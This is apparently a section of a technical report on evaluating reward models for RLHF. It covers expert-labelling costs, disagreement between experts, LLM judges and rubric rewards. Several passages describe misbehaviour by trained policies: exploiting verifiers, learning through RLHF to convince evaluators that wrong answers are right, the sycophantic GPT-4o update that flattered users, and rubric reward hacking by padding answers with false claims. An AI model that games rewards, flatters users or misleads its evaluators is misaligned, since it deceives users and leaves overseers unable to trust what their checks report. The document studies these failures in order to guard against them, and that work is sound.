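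GPT-4o labelled the answers in the direct test and also graded the policies' responses during training, so its errors could have affected both. Human annotators checked 1,000 of its labels and agreed closely with them. Scores on mathematics tests also fell after the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, so GPT-4o's judgement isn't the only evidence of the collapse.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can have very different outcomes. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against the same judge model on mathematics problems. Five collapsed, mostly because the policies learned to give empty answers, so a single run would have had an even chance of missing the flaw. In another experiment, restoring clipping improved the result of training on noisy rewards by about 6 points, more than the difference between any two verifiers in the table.

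A policy's result also depends on the training problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares policies trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers and finds that a strong verifier model matters most when answers are hard to check. Two verifiers may therefore train equally good policies on problems with simple numerical answers but very different ones on problems whose answers are harder to check.

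### When the judge shares the fault

A judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias the judge shares with the reward model doesn't. In the earlier example of two equally accurate reward models, the second scored quality plus length. At 25 nats, both policies had gained 5 in quality, but the second policy's responses were also 5 standard deviations longer, which halved its true gain.

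Suppose the judge also scores quality plus length. It gives the first policy a gain of 5 and the second a gain of 10, so the worse policy appears to have improved twice as much as the better one. At 100 nats the second policy's true gain is zero, but the judge gives it 20. Testing on more prompts would therefore increase confidence in the wrong ranking, and the error would grow with longer training.

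Human evaluators can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used 150 hours of human study to compare evaluators' verdicts with gold labels before and after RLHF. It found that training under widely accepted reward signals could make a policy better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, even though nobody had designed the rewards to encourage this.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right both before and after training, and evaluators always accept 80 per cent of the right ones. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept from 30 to 50 per cent, the share of all answers they accept rises from 55 to 65 per cent. A policy test based on their approval would show a 10-point improvement, even though the policy is no more accurate.

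The result can also depend on who does the judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A human judge drawn from the same pool as the reward model's annotators may repeat their inconsistencies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

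OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it, but the fault still reached users. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

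The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, the company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The final test therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

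OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally gave good results, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

It's also hard to say which change was responsible. The update combined better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Policy tests are still useful, since monitoring the released model exposed the fault within days. But none of the earlier measurements that OpenAI trusted could distinguish an answer that pleased people from one that served them well.

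### Separating the causes

*Spurious Rewards* recommends training with several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. To find out how much a reward model contributed, a developer could also train on the gold reward and use an independent judge. Comparing two reward models this way would require the same care over seeds and tuning as any other policy comparison.

For the random control, the developer can shuffle A's scores among the responses to each prompt. This keeps the size and spread of the scores but removes their connection to the responses. Any improvement over the starting model, when the starting model is tested with its best prompt format, then comes from training itself. The gold control uses the best reward available, such as a program that checks answers. If the gold reward does no better than the random one, the experiment can't separate good reward models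 from bad ones.

With $Y$ for the policy's final score, the share of the available improvement that reward model A delivers is

$$\frac{Y(A)-Y(\text{random})}{Y(\text{gold})-Y(\text{random})}$$

This resembles the normalised drop ratio, but it subtracts the result of random training instead of the starting score, which can make a large difference. Suppose A had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Measured from the starting score, that would be $25/29.1$, or 86 per cent, of the gain from correct rewards. The share falls to $(25-21.4)/(29.1-21.4)$, or 47 per cent, when measured from the random control. Some misleading gains would remain, since the reward for matching wrong labels would still score 35 per cent.

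To learn whether A's advantage depends on the starting model, the developer can train two different models, $m_1$ and $m_2$, with both reward models and compute

$$\big[Y(m_1,A)-Y(m_1,B)\big]-\big[Y(m_2,A)-Y(m_2,B)\big]$$

If A wins by 4 points with both $m_1$ and $m_2$, the difference between its leads is zero, and its advantage probably isn't specific to one model. If A wins by 4 with $m_1$ and loses by 2 with $m_2$, the difference is 6 points, and the average lead of 1 point describes neither case. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did badly with a Tulu policy, which may be an example of such a mismatch, but confirming this would require a crossed experiment.

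An independent judge should be trained on different data and, if it is a language model, belong to a different model family. The developer should have both this judge and the usual one grade the policies. If the usual judge rates A's policy above the one trained on the gold reward, but the independent judge rates the gold-trained policy higher, the usual judge most likely shares a bias with A. The judges should also check specifically for faults that the reward might encourage, such as flattery, which OpenAI's tests did not specifically check for.

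| Comparison | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|
| Random reward and the starting model | Improvement from training without useful information |
| Gold reward and random reward | Improvement that a good reward could produce in this set-up |
| Reward model A and random reward | What A's scores add |
| Reward model A and gold reward | What A's errors cost, if the training settings suit both |
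| A's lead over B with two starting models | Whether the lead depends on the starting model |
| The usual judge and an independent judge | Biases that could favour one of the policies |

The design needs 24 training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, four rewards and three seeds. If each run uses as much compute as Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the total is about 18,000 GPU-hours. A smaller policy would need less compute, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a weak policy may not exploit flaws that a stronger one would.

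The gold control is harder to arrange for specialised questions. A program can grade mathematics answers throughout training, but for drug interactions a pharmacist would have to grade every response the policy wrote during training. The developer could still run the random control and train several starting models, and ask the pharmacist to grade only the answers written after training.

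## Why expert judgements of trained policies are hard to obtain

A pharmacist has to label a set of test pairs only once, but has to judge every newly trained policy's answers from scratch.

Suppose the pharmacist compares a trained policy's answers with the starting policy's, one pair per prompt. The developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent, with a test that would find a difference only 5 per cent of the time if the policies were equally good. This takes

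$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

comparisons. At ten minutes each, that is 130 hours of a pharmacist's time.

| What the experts judge | Judgements | Hours at 10 minutes each | Hours at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of 780 pairs, for any number of reward models | 780 | 130 | 780 |
| One trained policy | 780 | 130 | 780 |
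| Ten trained policies | 7,800 | 1,300 | 7,800 |
| Ten trained policies, two experts per comparison | 15,600 | 2,600 | 15,600 |

The last column is realistic for some professions. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison. The paper puts a typical working year at 2,080 hours, so the bottom row comes to 7.5 years of work.

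Even those numbers cover only comparisons between each policy and the starting one. If two trained policies win 55 and 50 per cent of comparisons with the same opponent, telling them apart takes about 1,560 independent comparisons for each policy. Comparing the two directly needs far fewer, but ten policies make 45 pairs to test.

Expert judgements may cost more than training the policy. Patwardhan and colleagues valued their tasks at median wages, which works out at about $42 an hour. At that rate, 130 hours of expert time would cost about $5,500. One of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs used 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

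The direct test keeps its advantage even if the developer wants pairs written by the starting policy, because the developer can test every candidate reward model on the same pairs until the starting policy changes.

### Specialists for the pairs, benchmarks for the policies

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected the public comparisons used in several experiments in earlier sections. People with relevant degrees labelled the science pairs, people with software engineering experience labelled the code pairs, and fluent speakers labelled the pairs in 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each of more than 40,000 pairs.

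The team then trained reward models on these labels and used RLOO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two of them and an older Nvidia reward model. The starting policy scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Accuracy on JudgeBench (%) | Policy's Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (general, science and code) | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
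| Older model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The multilingual reward model had the highest accuracy on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it scored lowest of the three on Arena-Hard. One possible reason is that its training run used multilingual prompts, which may have prepared the policy poorly for a mostly English test. Another is that the English reward model favours long answers, and if the judge model behind Arena-Hard does too, it may have overrated the policy trained with that reward model. When both answers were short, the English reward model scored the right one higher 84.6 per cent of the time, but this fell to 59.8 per cent when the wrong answer was long. The multilingual model's figure fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent.

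Specialists could have helped settle this by reading the two policies' answers. But the policies' scores came from three automatic benchmarks, so the people who had labelled the pairs never judged those answers.

### Who counts as an expert

The requirements for experts vary a lot. For the science part of HelpSteer3, a relevant degree was enough to apply. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation, and their experts averaged 14 years. Applicants also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10 per cent of them got to contribute tasks.

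For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write questions about law and finance and the criteria for grading the answers. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or six years' experience.

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) used 38 people for *ProfBench*, another Nvidia benchmark, which has tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. They generally wanted scientists with doctorates from one of the world's top 100 universities, and business experts with two years at a well-known bank or consultancy. The business sections are called "Finance MBA" and "Consulting MBA", but only about 7 of the 38 held an MBA and 17 a doctorate. The other 14 had related degrees and work experience. Those 14 may be just as good at judging a bond issue, but "expert-graded" can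 cover graders with quite different qualifications.

An expert in the wrong branch of a field may be little better than a layperson. The questions in *PRBench* concern 114 countries and territories and 47 jurisdictions within the United States, and each contributor wrote only about topics they knew. *LLMEval-Med* (2025), a clinical benchmark, assigned work according to each physician's speciality. Matching experts to topics makes recruitment harder and divides the sample into smaller groups. If a developer spreads 780 comparisons evenly over the 12 legal topics in *PRBench*, each topic gets 65, and the win rate for each topic has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The developer might learn that a policy is better at law overall without knowing whether it has become worse at tax.

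People with these qualifications usually have other work, so to attract them *ProfBench* often paid more per hour than a full-time job in the same field. Each task took its author 10 to 20 hours, including writing the prompt and criteria and grading three answers. The 80 tasks therefore took 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41 per cent of the criteria at some stage.

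### Long answers and private documents

An expert probably needs more than ten minutes to judge an answer that is several pages long and depends on other documents. *ProfBench* asks for reports that a professional might request from a junior colleague, and its tasks come with an average of about 25 pages of source material. The average was 142 pages before the annotators cut the documents to fit the models' limits.

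In *GDPval*, each model produced three deliverables for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each deliverable. At an hour each, the 1,980 gradings per model would take one person nearly a working year, although experts sometimes ranked several models' work together. The results still depend on only 220 tasks, and nine gradings of one task give the developer less information than one grading of each of nine tasks.

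Training can make judging slower. A reward model that favours length will produce a policy whose answers take longer to read, so experts need the most time for the policies that most need checking.

Much professional work is confidential. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that required personal data or proprietary software, and *ProfBench* barred documents that weren't publicly available. HelpSteer3 told annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so its specialists would not have judged the question about a drug interaction. A hospital can test a policy on real patient notes, but only with people allowed to read them, probably its own busy staff.

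Fatigue is harder to quantify. A pharmacist judging 780 pairs would spend more than three full working weeks on similar questions, and when tired might stop looking up doses and pick the answer that looks more thorough. The developer can hide a few repeated pairs in later sessions to see whether the verdicts change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions to find unstable judgements in general, though their evidence comes from ordinary annotators rather than professionals. Mixing the policies within every session also helps, because otherwise the policy judged last gets the least careful reading.

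### When qualified people disagree

Three more medical studies show how much agreement depends on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) measured agreement between physicians on five sets of clinical cases. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists each labelled 50 cases from a benchmark on choosing cancer treatment, choosing from four labels for each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria for grading the replies.

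Some of the figures below are Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Source | What the experts decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 71% |
| *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* | How to score answers to clinical cases | 67% to 95%, depending on the cases |
| *OpenMTB-Audit* | Which of four labels fits a cancer case | 68% (kappa 0.55) |
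| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* | Whether a reply meets clinical standards | Disagreement in 22.5% of cases |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa 0.59 |
| *ProfBench* | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa 0.91 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Which response is better, and by how much | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |

The HelpSteer3 agreement figure is surprisingly high for a question of preference, partly because of filtering. For each pair, the team kept the three verdicts that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five people scored a pair −2, 1, 2, 2 and 2, only the three 2s would remain, in perfect agreement. This may be a sensible way to clean training data, but it makes the figure overstate how often two specialists would agree.

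*ProfBench* and *PRBench* asked experts the same kind of yes-or-no question but got very different results. Many *ProfBench* criteria require a specific result, such as a pH of 9.05 ± 0.05, which is easy to check. Whether a lawyer's answer adequately explains a risk is more debatable. When experts reviewed the *PRBench* criteria, they agreed with 93.9 per cent of them, so they disagreed more over whether answers met the criteria than over the criteria themselves. This comparison is rough because the 93.9 per cent isn't adjusted for chance agreement.

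Disagreement limits the accuracy that a reward model can achieve on a test set. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability $a$. Two experts then agree with probability

$$A = a^2+(1-a)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\right)$$

The 71 per cent agreement in *GDPval* gives $a = 0.82$, so a perfect reward model would score only 82 per cent on labels from one such expert. A reward model that scores 90 per cent on these labels has probably learned that expert's habits.

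The same errors increase the number of comparisons a policy test needs. A policy that is truly better on 55 per cent of prompts would win only 53.2 per cent of the experts' verdicts, and detecting that takes $780/(2A-1)^2$ comparisons, or about 1,860. The developer has to collect the extra comparisons again for every policy.

If a second expert judges every pair, with the same 71 per cent agreement, the number of prompts needed falls to about 1,320, but the number of judgements rises to 2,640. It is more efficient to use one expert per prompt and get a second opinion on only a sample, to measure agreement.

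All this assumes that experts' errors are independent, which they often aren't. One of the two oncologists agreed with all 50 of the benchmark's labels and the other with 34, and *OpenMTB-Audit* describes the disagreement as structured rather than random. The two may have differed in clinical judgement, or one may have applied the definitions strictly while the other chose what they would do in practice. *HealthBench* also lists differences in speciality and risk tolerance among the causes of disagreement between doctors. Adding more doctors with the same outlook would make the win rate more precise but wouldn't resolve such a disagreement.

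### What a layperson can't see

Paid crowd workers are readily available and can tell whether an answer is clear and polite, but they may not notice that it recommends two drugs that shouldn't be taken together.

This could affect both tests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and that the more polished answer is right half the time. Experts notice the error in 90 per cent of pairs and lay raters in 30 per cent. Anyone who misses it picks the more polished answer. Two simple reward models would then have the following accuracies.

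| What the reward model scores | Accuracy on lay labels (%) | Accuracy on expert labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only polish | 85 | 55 |
| Only correctness | 65 | 95 |

A developer with only lay labels would choose the first reward model and train a policy to write polished answers, whether right or wrong. Lay raters would probably approve of the policy too. When it gave a polished wrong answer and the other policy gave a plain right one, they would choose the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for experts. The direct and indirect tests would both favour the wrong reward model. Training may also make the errors harder to spot, as in the earlier study where RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.

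These professional benchmarks provide little direct evidence for any of this, because they didn't have specialists and laypeople judge the same answers. The gap between the two groups' judgements probably varies a lot between questions. Most people can judge whether a letter to a landlord is firm enough, even if they can't tell whether it cites the right statute.

Experts don't always put correctness first. In *GDPval*, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work highest overall, though it stood out for formatting and layout while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. HelpSteer3's code annotators had instructions to consider comments and coding style as well. A reward model trained only on their choices was right on just 54.8 per cent of JudgeBench's coding pairs, where only correctness counts. Developers who want experts to find errors therefore need to ask for that explicitly.

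### Making expert hours go further

The simplest way to reduce the number of expert comparisons is to skip prompts on which the two policies give practically the same answer. Suppose the answers differ in substance on only 40 per cent of prompts, and the experts choose at random on the rest. An overall win rate of 55 per cent then means 62.5 per cent on the prompts where the answers differ, and detecting that takes about 125 comparisons instead of 780. The developer should set the rule for selecting prompts in advance, such as including only those where the recommended drug or dose differs. The 62.5 per cent describes only the selected prompts, so a report should also give the overall figure. A few of the skipped prompts are worth checking too, in case the rule missed a dangerous difference in wording.

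*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used expert time in a similar way to correct a benchmark of medical calculations. An automatic process produced new labels, and physicians worked out the answers to only 50 disputed items. The new labels matched the physicians' answers better than the original ones did. But the disputed items weren't a random sample, so they can't show how often the remaining labels are wrong.

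The developer can also use fewer comparisons by stopping as soon as the result is clear. Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s does this with a running total. With the win rates used here, each win for the trained policy adds 0.095 and each loss subtracts 0.105. The developer declares the policy better if the total reaches 3.47, and stops without finding a lead if it falls to −1.58. The error rates are about the same as in the original design, but the test takes about 490 comparisons on average if the true win rate is 55 per cent, and 290 if it is 50 per cent. An ordinary test isn't reliable if the developer checks it along the way, because ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of finding a difference between equally good policies from 5 to about 19 per cent.

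Experts can also write grading criteria instead of judging each answer themselves. *PRBench* has 19,356 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Akyürek and colleagues used them to grade 20 models. *ProfBench* graded more than 40 models with criteria that took at most 1,600 hours to produce. That is at most 40 hours per model, and the average falls with each additional model graded. Someone still has to check each answer against the criteria, but once an expert has written down the correct pH, for example, a student or a judge model may be able to do it.

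Experts write the criteria before they see the new policy's answers, so the criteria can miss faults that training introduces. If training teaches the policy to invent citations and no criterion covers this, its score won't fall, but an expert who reads the answers might notice.

That is a good reason to have experts check a random sample of the answers even when someone cheaper grades all of them. The sample can also correct the cheaper grader's bias. Let $\bar e$ be the win rate according to the experts on the sample, $\bar g_s$ the cheaper grader's win rate on the same sample, and $\bar g$ the cheaper grader's win rate on a very large set. The corrected estimate is

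$$\hat w = \bar e + \lambda\,(\bar g-\bar g_s)$$

For win rates near one half, the best value of $\lambda$ is about $2A-1$, where $A$ is now the grader's agreement with the experts. The number of expert comparisons needed is then multiplied by $1-(2A-1)^2$. It falls from 780 to about 500 with 80 per cent agreement, which is useful but perhaps less than hoped, and to about 150 with 95 per cent agreement.

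### When accuracy is the only affordable test

Suppose a developer has ten candidate reward models and 200 expert hours, enough for 1,200 ten-minute judgements. If the experts judged ten trained policies, each policy would get 120 comparisons and a margin of error of about 9 points, too wide to detect most real differences. If they labelled 1,200 pairs instead, the same labels could test every candidate, and an accuracy of about 75 per cent would have a margin of 2.5 points.

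A better plan is to split the budget. Experts could label 600 pairs, enough to reject the bad reward models, and then use 600 prompts to compare the policies trained with two of the remaining models. The comparison would have about a 69 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent in the experts' verdicts, and a better chance if the developer skips prompts where the policies agree.

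The plan fails if each judgement takes an hour, because 200 hours then yields only 200 judgements. A comparison of two policies would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The developer could still detect a large difference, but not the small ones that usually separate good reward models. The plan also fails when the policy changes every week, or when the only qualified people can spare just a few afternoons. In these cases, accuracy on a small expert-labelled set may be the only measure the developer can get.

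A report based on such a test can state that reward model A matched a pharmacist's choice on 78 per cent of pairs, and that two pharmacists agreed with each other on 80 per cent of a sample. It should give the agreement before any filtering and list the specialities and kinds of question the labels don't cover. It should not claim that A trains a better policy than a reward model that scored 75 per cent, since the studies comparing the two tests found that differences of this size poorly predict which policy is better. It also should not call the policy's advice safe or expert-approved, because no pharmacist has read any of it.

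## Models that stand in for expert judges

A developer who can't afford to have a pharmacist grade every new policy's answers can use a model instead, which is cheap and can grade thousands of answers overnight. The usefulness of the grades depends on how much pharmacy knowledge the model has and where that knowledge came from.

### Four substitutes and what they know

A user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. Taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding, so a good answer advises against ibuprofen and suggests an alternative.

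A stronger reward model can stand in for the pharmacist by supplying the gold reward, as one does in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It learns what to prefer from the people who labelled its training pairs. A gold model trained only on HelpSteer3 would have learned nothing from specialists about this question, because the dataset's annotators had to skip requests for medical advice. It might score a polished answer that allows the ibuprofen above a blunt one that forbids it. A proxy trained on its labels could learn the same preference, and the gold-reward curve would then keep rising.

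A developer can also tell a judge model to act as a pharmacist, but this instruction gives it no knowledge of pharmacology beyond what it learned from its training text. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that a judge without the latest guidelines may score an outdated answer above a current one, and suggests letting it look up current sources.

A reference answer gives a judge more information, because it shows how an expert answered the same question. But the judge may mark down a good answer that differs from the reference, such as one that recommends a heat pack where the expert recommended paracetamol. The judge in *SkillForge* (2026), which grades technical support for cloud computing, therefore treats the expert's response as one acceptable solution among several. *Objective Matters* (2026) gives its legal judge both an expert role and a reference answer. If the policy's answer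 contains an error on a point the reference doesn't cover, the judge has to spot it unaided.

An expert-written rubric lists what a good answer must contain and how much each item matters, so the judge can recognise good answers that look quite different. The rubric doesn't help the judge catch faults that nobody listed, and the expert's rules may not apply where the user lives. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench cases for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. One case, about chest pain, came from Brazil, and its translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 responses met that criterion, but 48 of them met the adapted one because they gave Japan's ambulance number, 119. The score of one of these 48 responses rose from 0.51 to 0.84, although its text was unchanged.

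Expert rubrics can also contain plain mistakes. Over a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One of those rubrics deducted 8 points for correct first aid.

### Agreement with experts, and between them

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare two models' answers to 25 questions in their own field, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. The other comparisons in the table below are medical and use yes-or-no verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that HealthBench's developers checked their grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) gives counts of how GPT-4.1 and pairs of clinicians judged 5,105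 items. Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader configurations on 997 criteria.

| Source | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | Agreement | 64% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | Agreement | 60% | 72% |
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* | Macro-F1, from its counts | 0.62 | 0.63 |
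| Hisada and colleagues | Balanced F1 | 0.795–0.851, against settled labels | 0.756 |

As a judge, GPT-4 fell well short of the dietitians and psychologists, and their explanations suggest why. It tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers that a client could follow. It also often missed inaccurate or harmful advice that the experts caught. When Szymanski and colleagues put the same questions to laypeople, GPT-4 agreed with them 80 per cent of the time in both fields. The researchers suggest that developers had trained the model mostly on lay preferences.

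Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the dietitians to 68 per cent and with the psychologists to 64 per cent. With only 25 questions in each field, a difference of 4 percentage points may come from a single question. The persona lowered agreement on some narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer, where agreement with the psychologists fell from 70 to 40 per cent, though probably on only about ten questions. The persona is easy to add, but these results are very little evidence that it helps.

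HealthBench's grader did about as well as a physician, perhaps because it had physicians' criteria to apply. It is also a newer model than GPT-4 and had an easier kind of question to answer. Its macro-F1 was 0.709. This measure averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common one. Simple agreement rates don't prevent this. According to the counts in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, GPT-4.1 agreed with a given clinician 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent between clinicians. A grader that always answered yes would have agreed with a clinician 78.8 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been only 0.44.

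All nine of Hisada and colleagues' graders scored higher against the reference labels than the physicians scored against each other, but this comparison favours the models. The physicians had settled the labels by discussing their disagreements, whereas the physicians' scores against each other came from their verdicts before that discussion. Against the settled labels, the physicians' own grades scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any model, though this comparison favours the physicians because their grades had helped to settle the labels. Simple agreement rates can mislead in the same way. By the previous section's formula, experts who agree with each other 71 per cent of the time may each be right 82 per cent of the time. A judge that matched the truth 75 per cent of the time would seem to beat them, although it makes more mistakes. The same caution applies to *SkillForge*, which reports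 that its judge agreed with the consensus of two experts over 90 per cent of the time.

A model judge's score also depends on which experts it is compared with. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared judges with two groups of physicians and describes the physicians' agreement with each other as "substantial but non-uniform". GPT-5.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.779 against the mostly junior group and 0.738 against the mostly senior one. A judge trained with physicians' supervision scored 0.844 and 0.808. An 8-billion-parameter model without that training also did slightly better than GPT-5.1 against both groups, so a developer can't assume that the most powerful model is the best grader.

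None of these figures measures how often the judge is right. The counts from the 5,105 verdicts are equally compatible with GPT-4.1 always being right and with it being right only where both clinicians agreed with it. In the first case, the clinicians were right 78.5 per cent of the time. In the second, GPT-4.1 was right 66.2 per cent of the time and the clinicians about 87.6 per cent.

There is less evidence from law, and it is not very encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and found that another model's grades for the written work diverged substantially from the human examiners' grades. The examiners noticed that some answers looked professionally drafted at first glance, which can mislead a grader without legal knowledge. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared three open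 models with one legal expert on material from ten cases. With only one expert as the standard, it is hard to tell a judge's error from a difference of opinion.

### Training a policy on a rubric

Developers also use rubrics to supply the reward. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

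when all the weights are positive. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards like this to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria the policy's answers met. A panel of three more powerful models from different companies then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

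Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Macro-F1 with medical experts | Rejected, medical | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 15–21% | 19–28% |

The two judges differed by only 4 points in their agreement with medical experts on ordinary answers. The panel's members scored about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, and Mahmoud and colleagues place those scores within the range of agreement between human experts on HealthBench and PRBench. A developer who looked only at these figures might have chosen GPT-4o-mini because it was cheaper. But by the end of training, most of the new credit GPT-4o-mini gave on medical questions was for criteria that all three stronger models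 judged unmet. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the other judge kept nearly all of its gain.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose a criterion for the warfarin question requires a warning about bleeding and a list of symptoms. A judge might give credit for the warning alone, assume that recommending paracetamol implies the warning, or accept a vague remark about drug interactions. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a simple test for such errors, which is to delete the relevant passage from an answer and see whether the judge still gives credit.

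A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the starting policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the starting policy's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

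The likely reason is that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain. Listing what a good answer about warfarin should mention is fairly easy, but an answer can be wrong in too many ways to list. A policy can therefore earn more reward by adding material, and loses almost none if some of it is false. During training, the answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because nobody retrained the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

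This is overoptimisation as Gao and colleagues described it, with a rubric as the proxy, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer the starting policy, because no expert compared the two policies' answers. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which is reasonable but puts the trained policy at a disadvantage. The rubrics also came from an automatic process, which put 8.6 per cent of the weight on faults to avoid, compared with 22.5 per cent from HealthBench's physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues nevertheless report the same pattern on HealthBench. Each set-up had only one training run.

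A higher rubric score is evidence that the policy's answers cover more of the listed points, but it doesn't show that a pharmacist would prefer them. A developer can find that out only by showing a pharmacist some of both policies' answers without the rubric.

Several methods are meant to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a random subset of the criteria at each step so the policy can't rely on any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reduces the reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, which discourages padding but not false claims.

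Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training. They give the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in every run, whereas the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The gap can show that the policy has stopped getting closer to the rubric, but not that the rubric is wrong.

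### When one family of models does everything

Suppose a developer uses one company's models to label the preference pairs, supply the reward and judge the trained policy. If those models all wrongly treat ibuprofen as safe with warfarin, the labels will favour answers that allow the combination, the policy will learn to give them, and the judge will approve them. The checks will all agree on answers that a pharmacist would reject.

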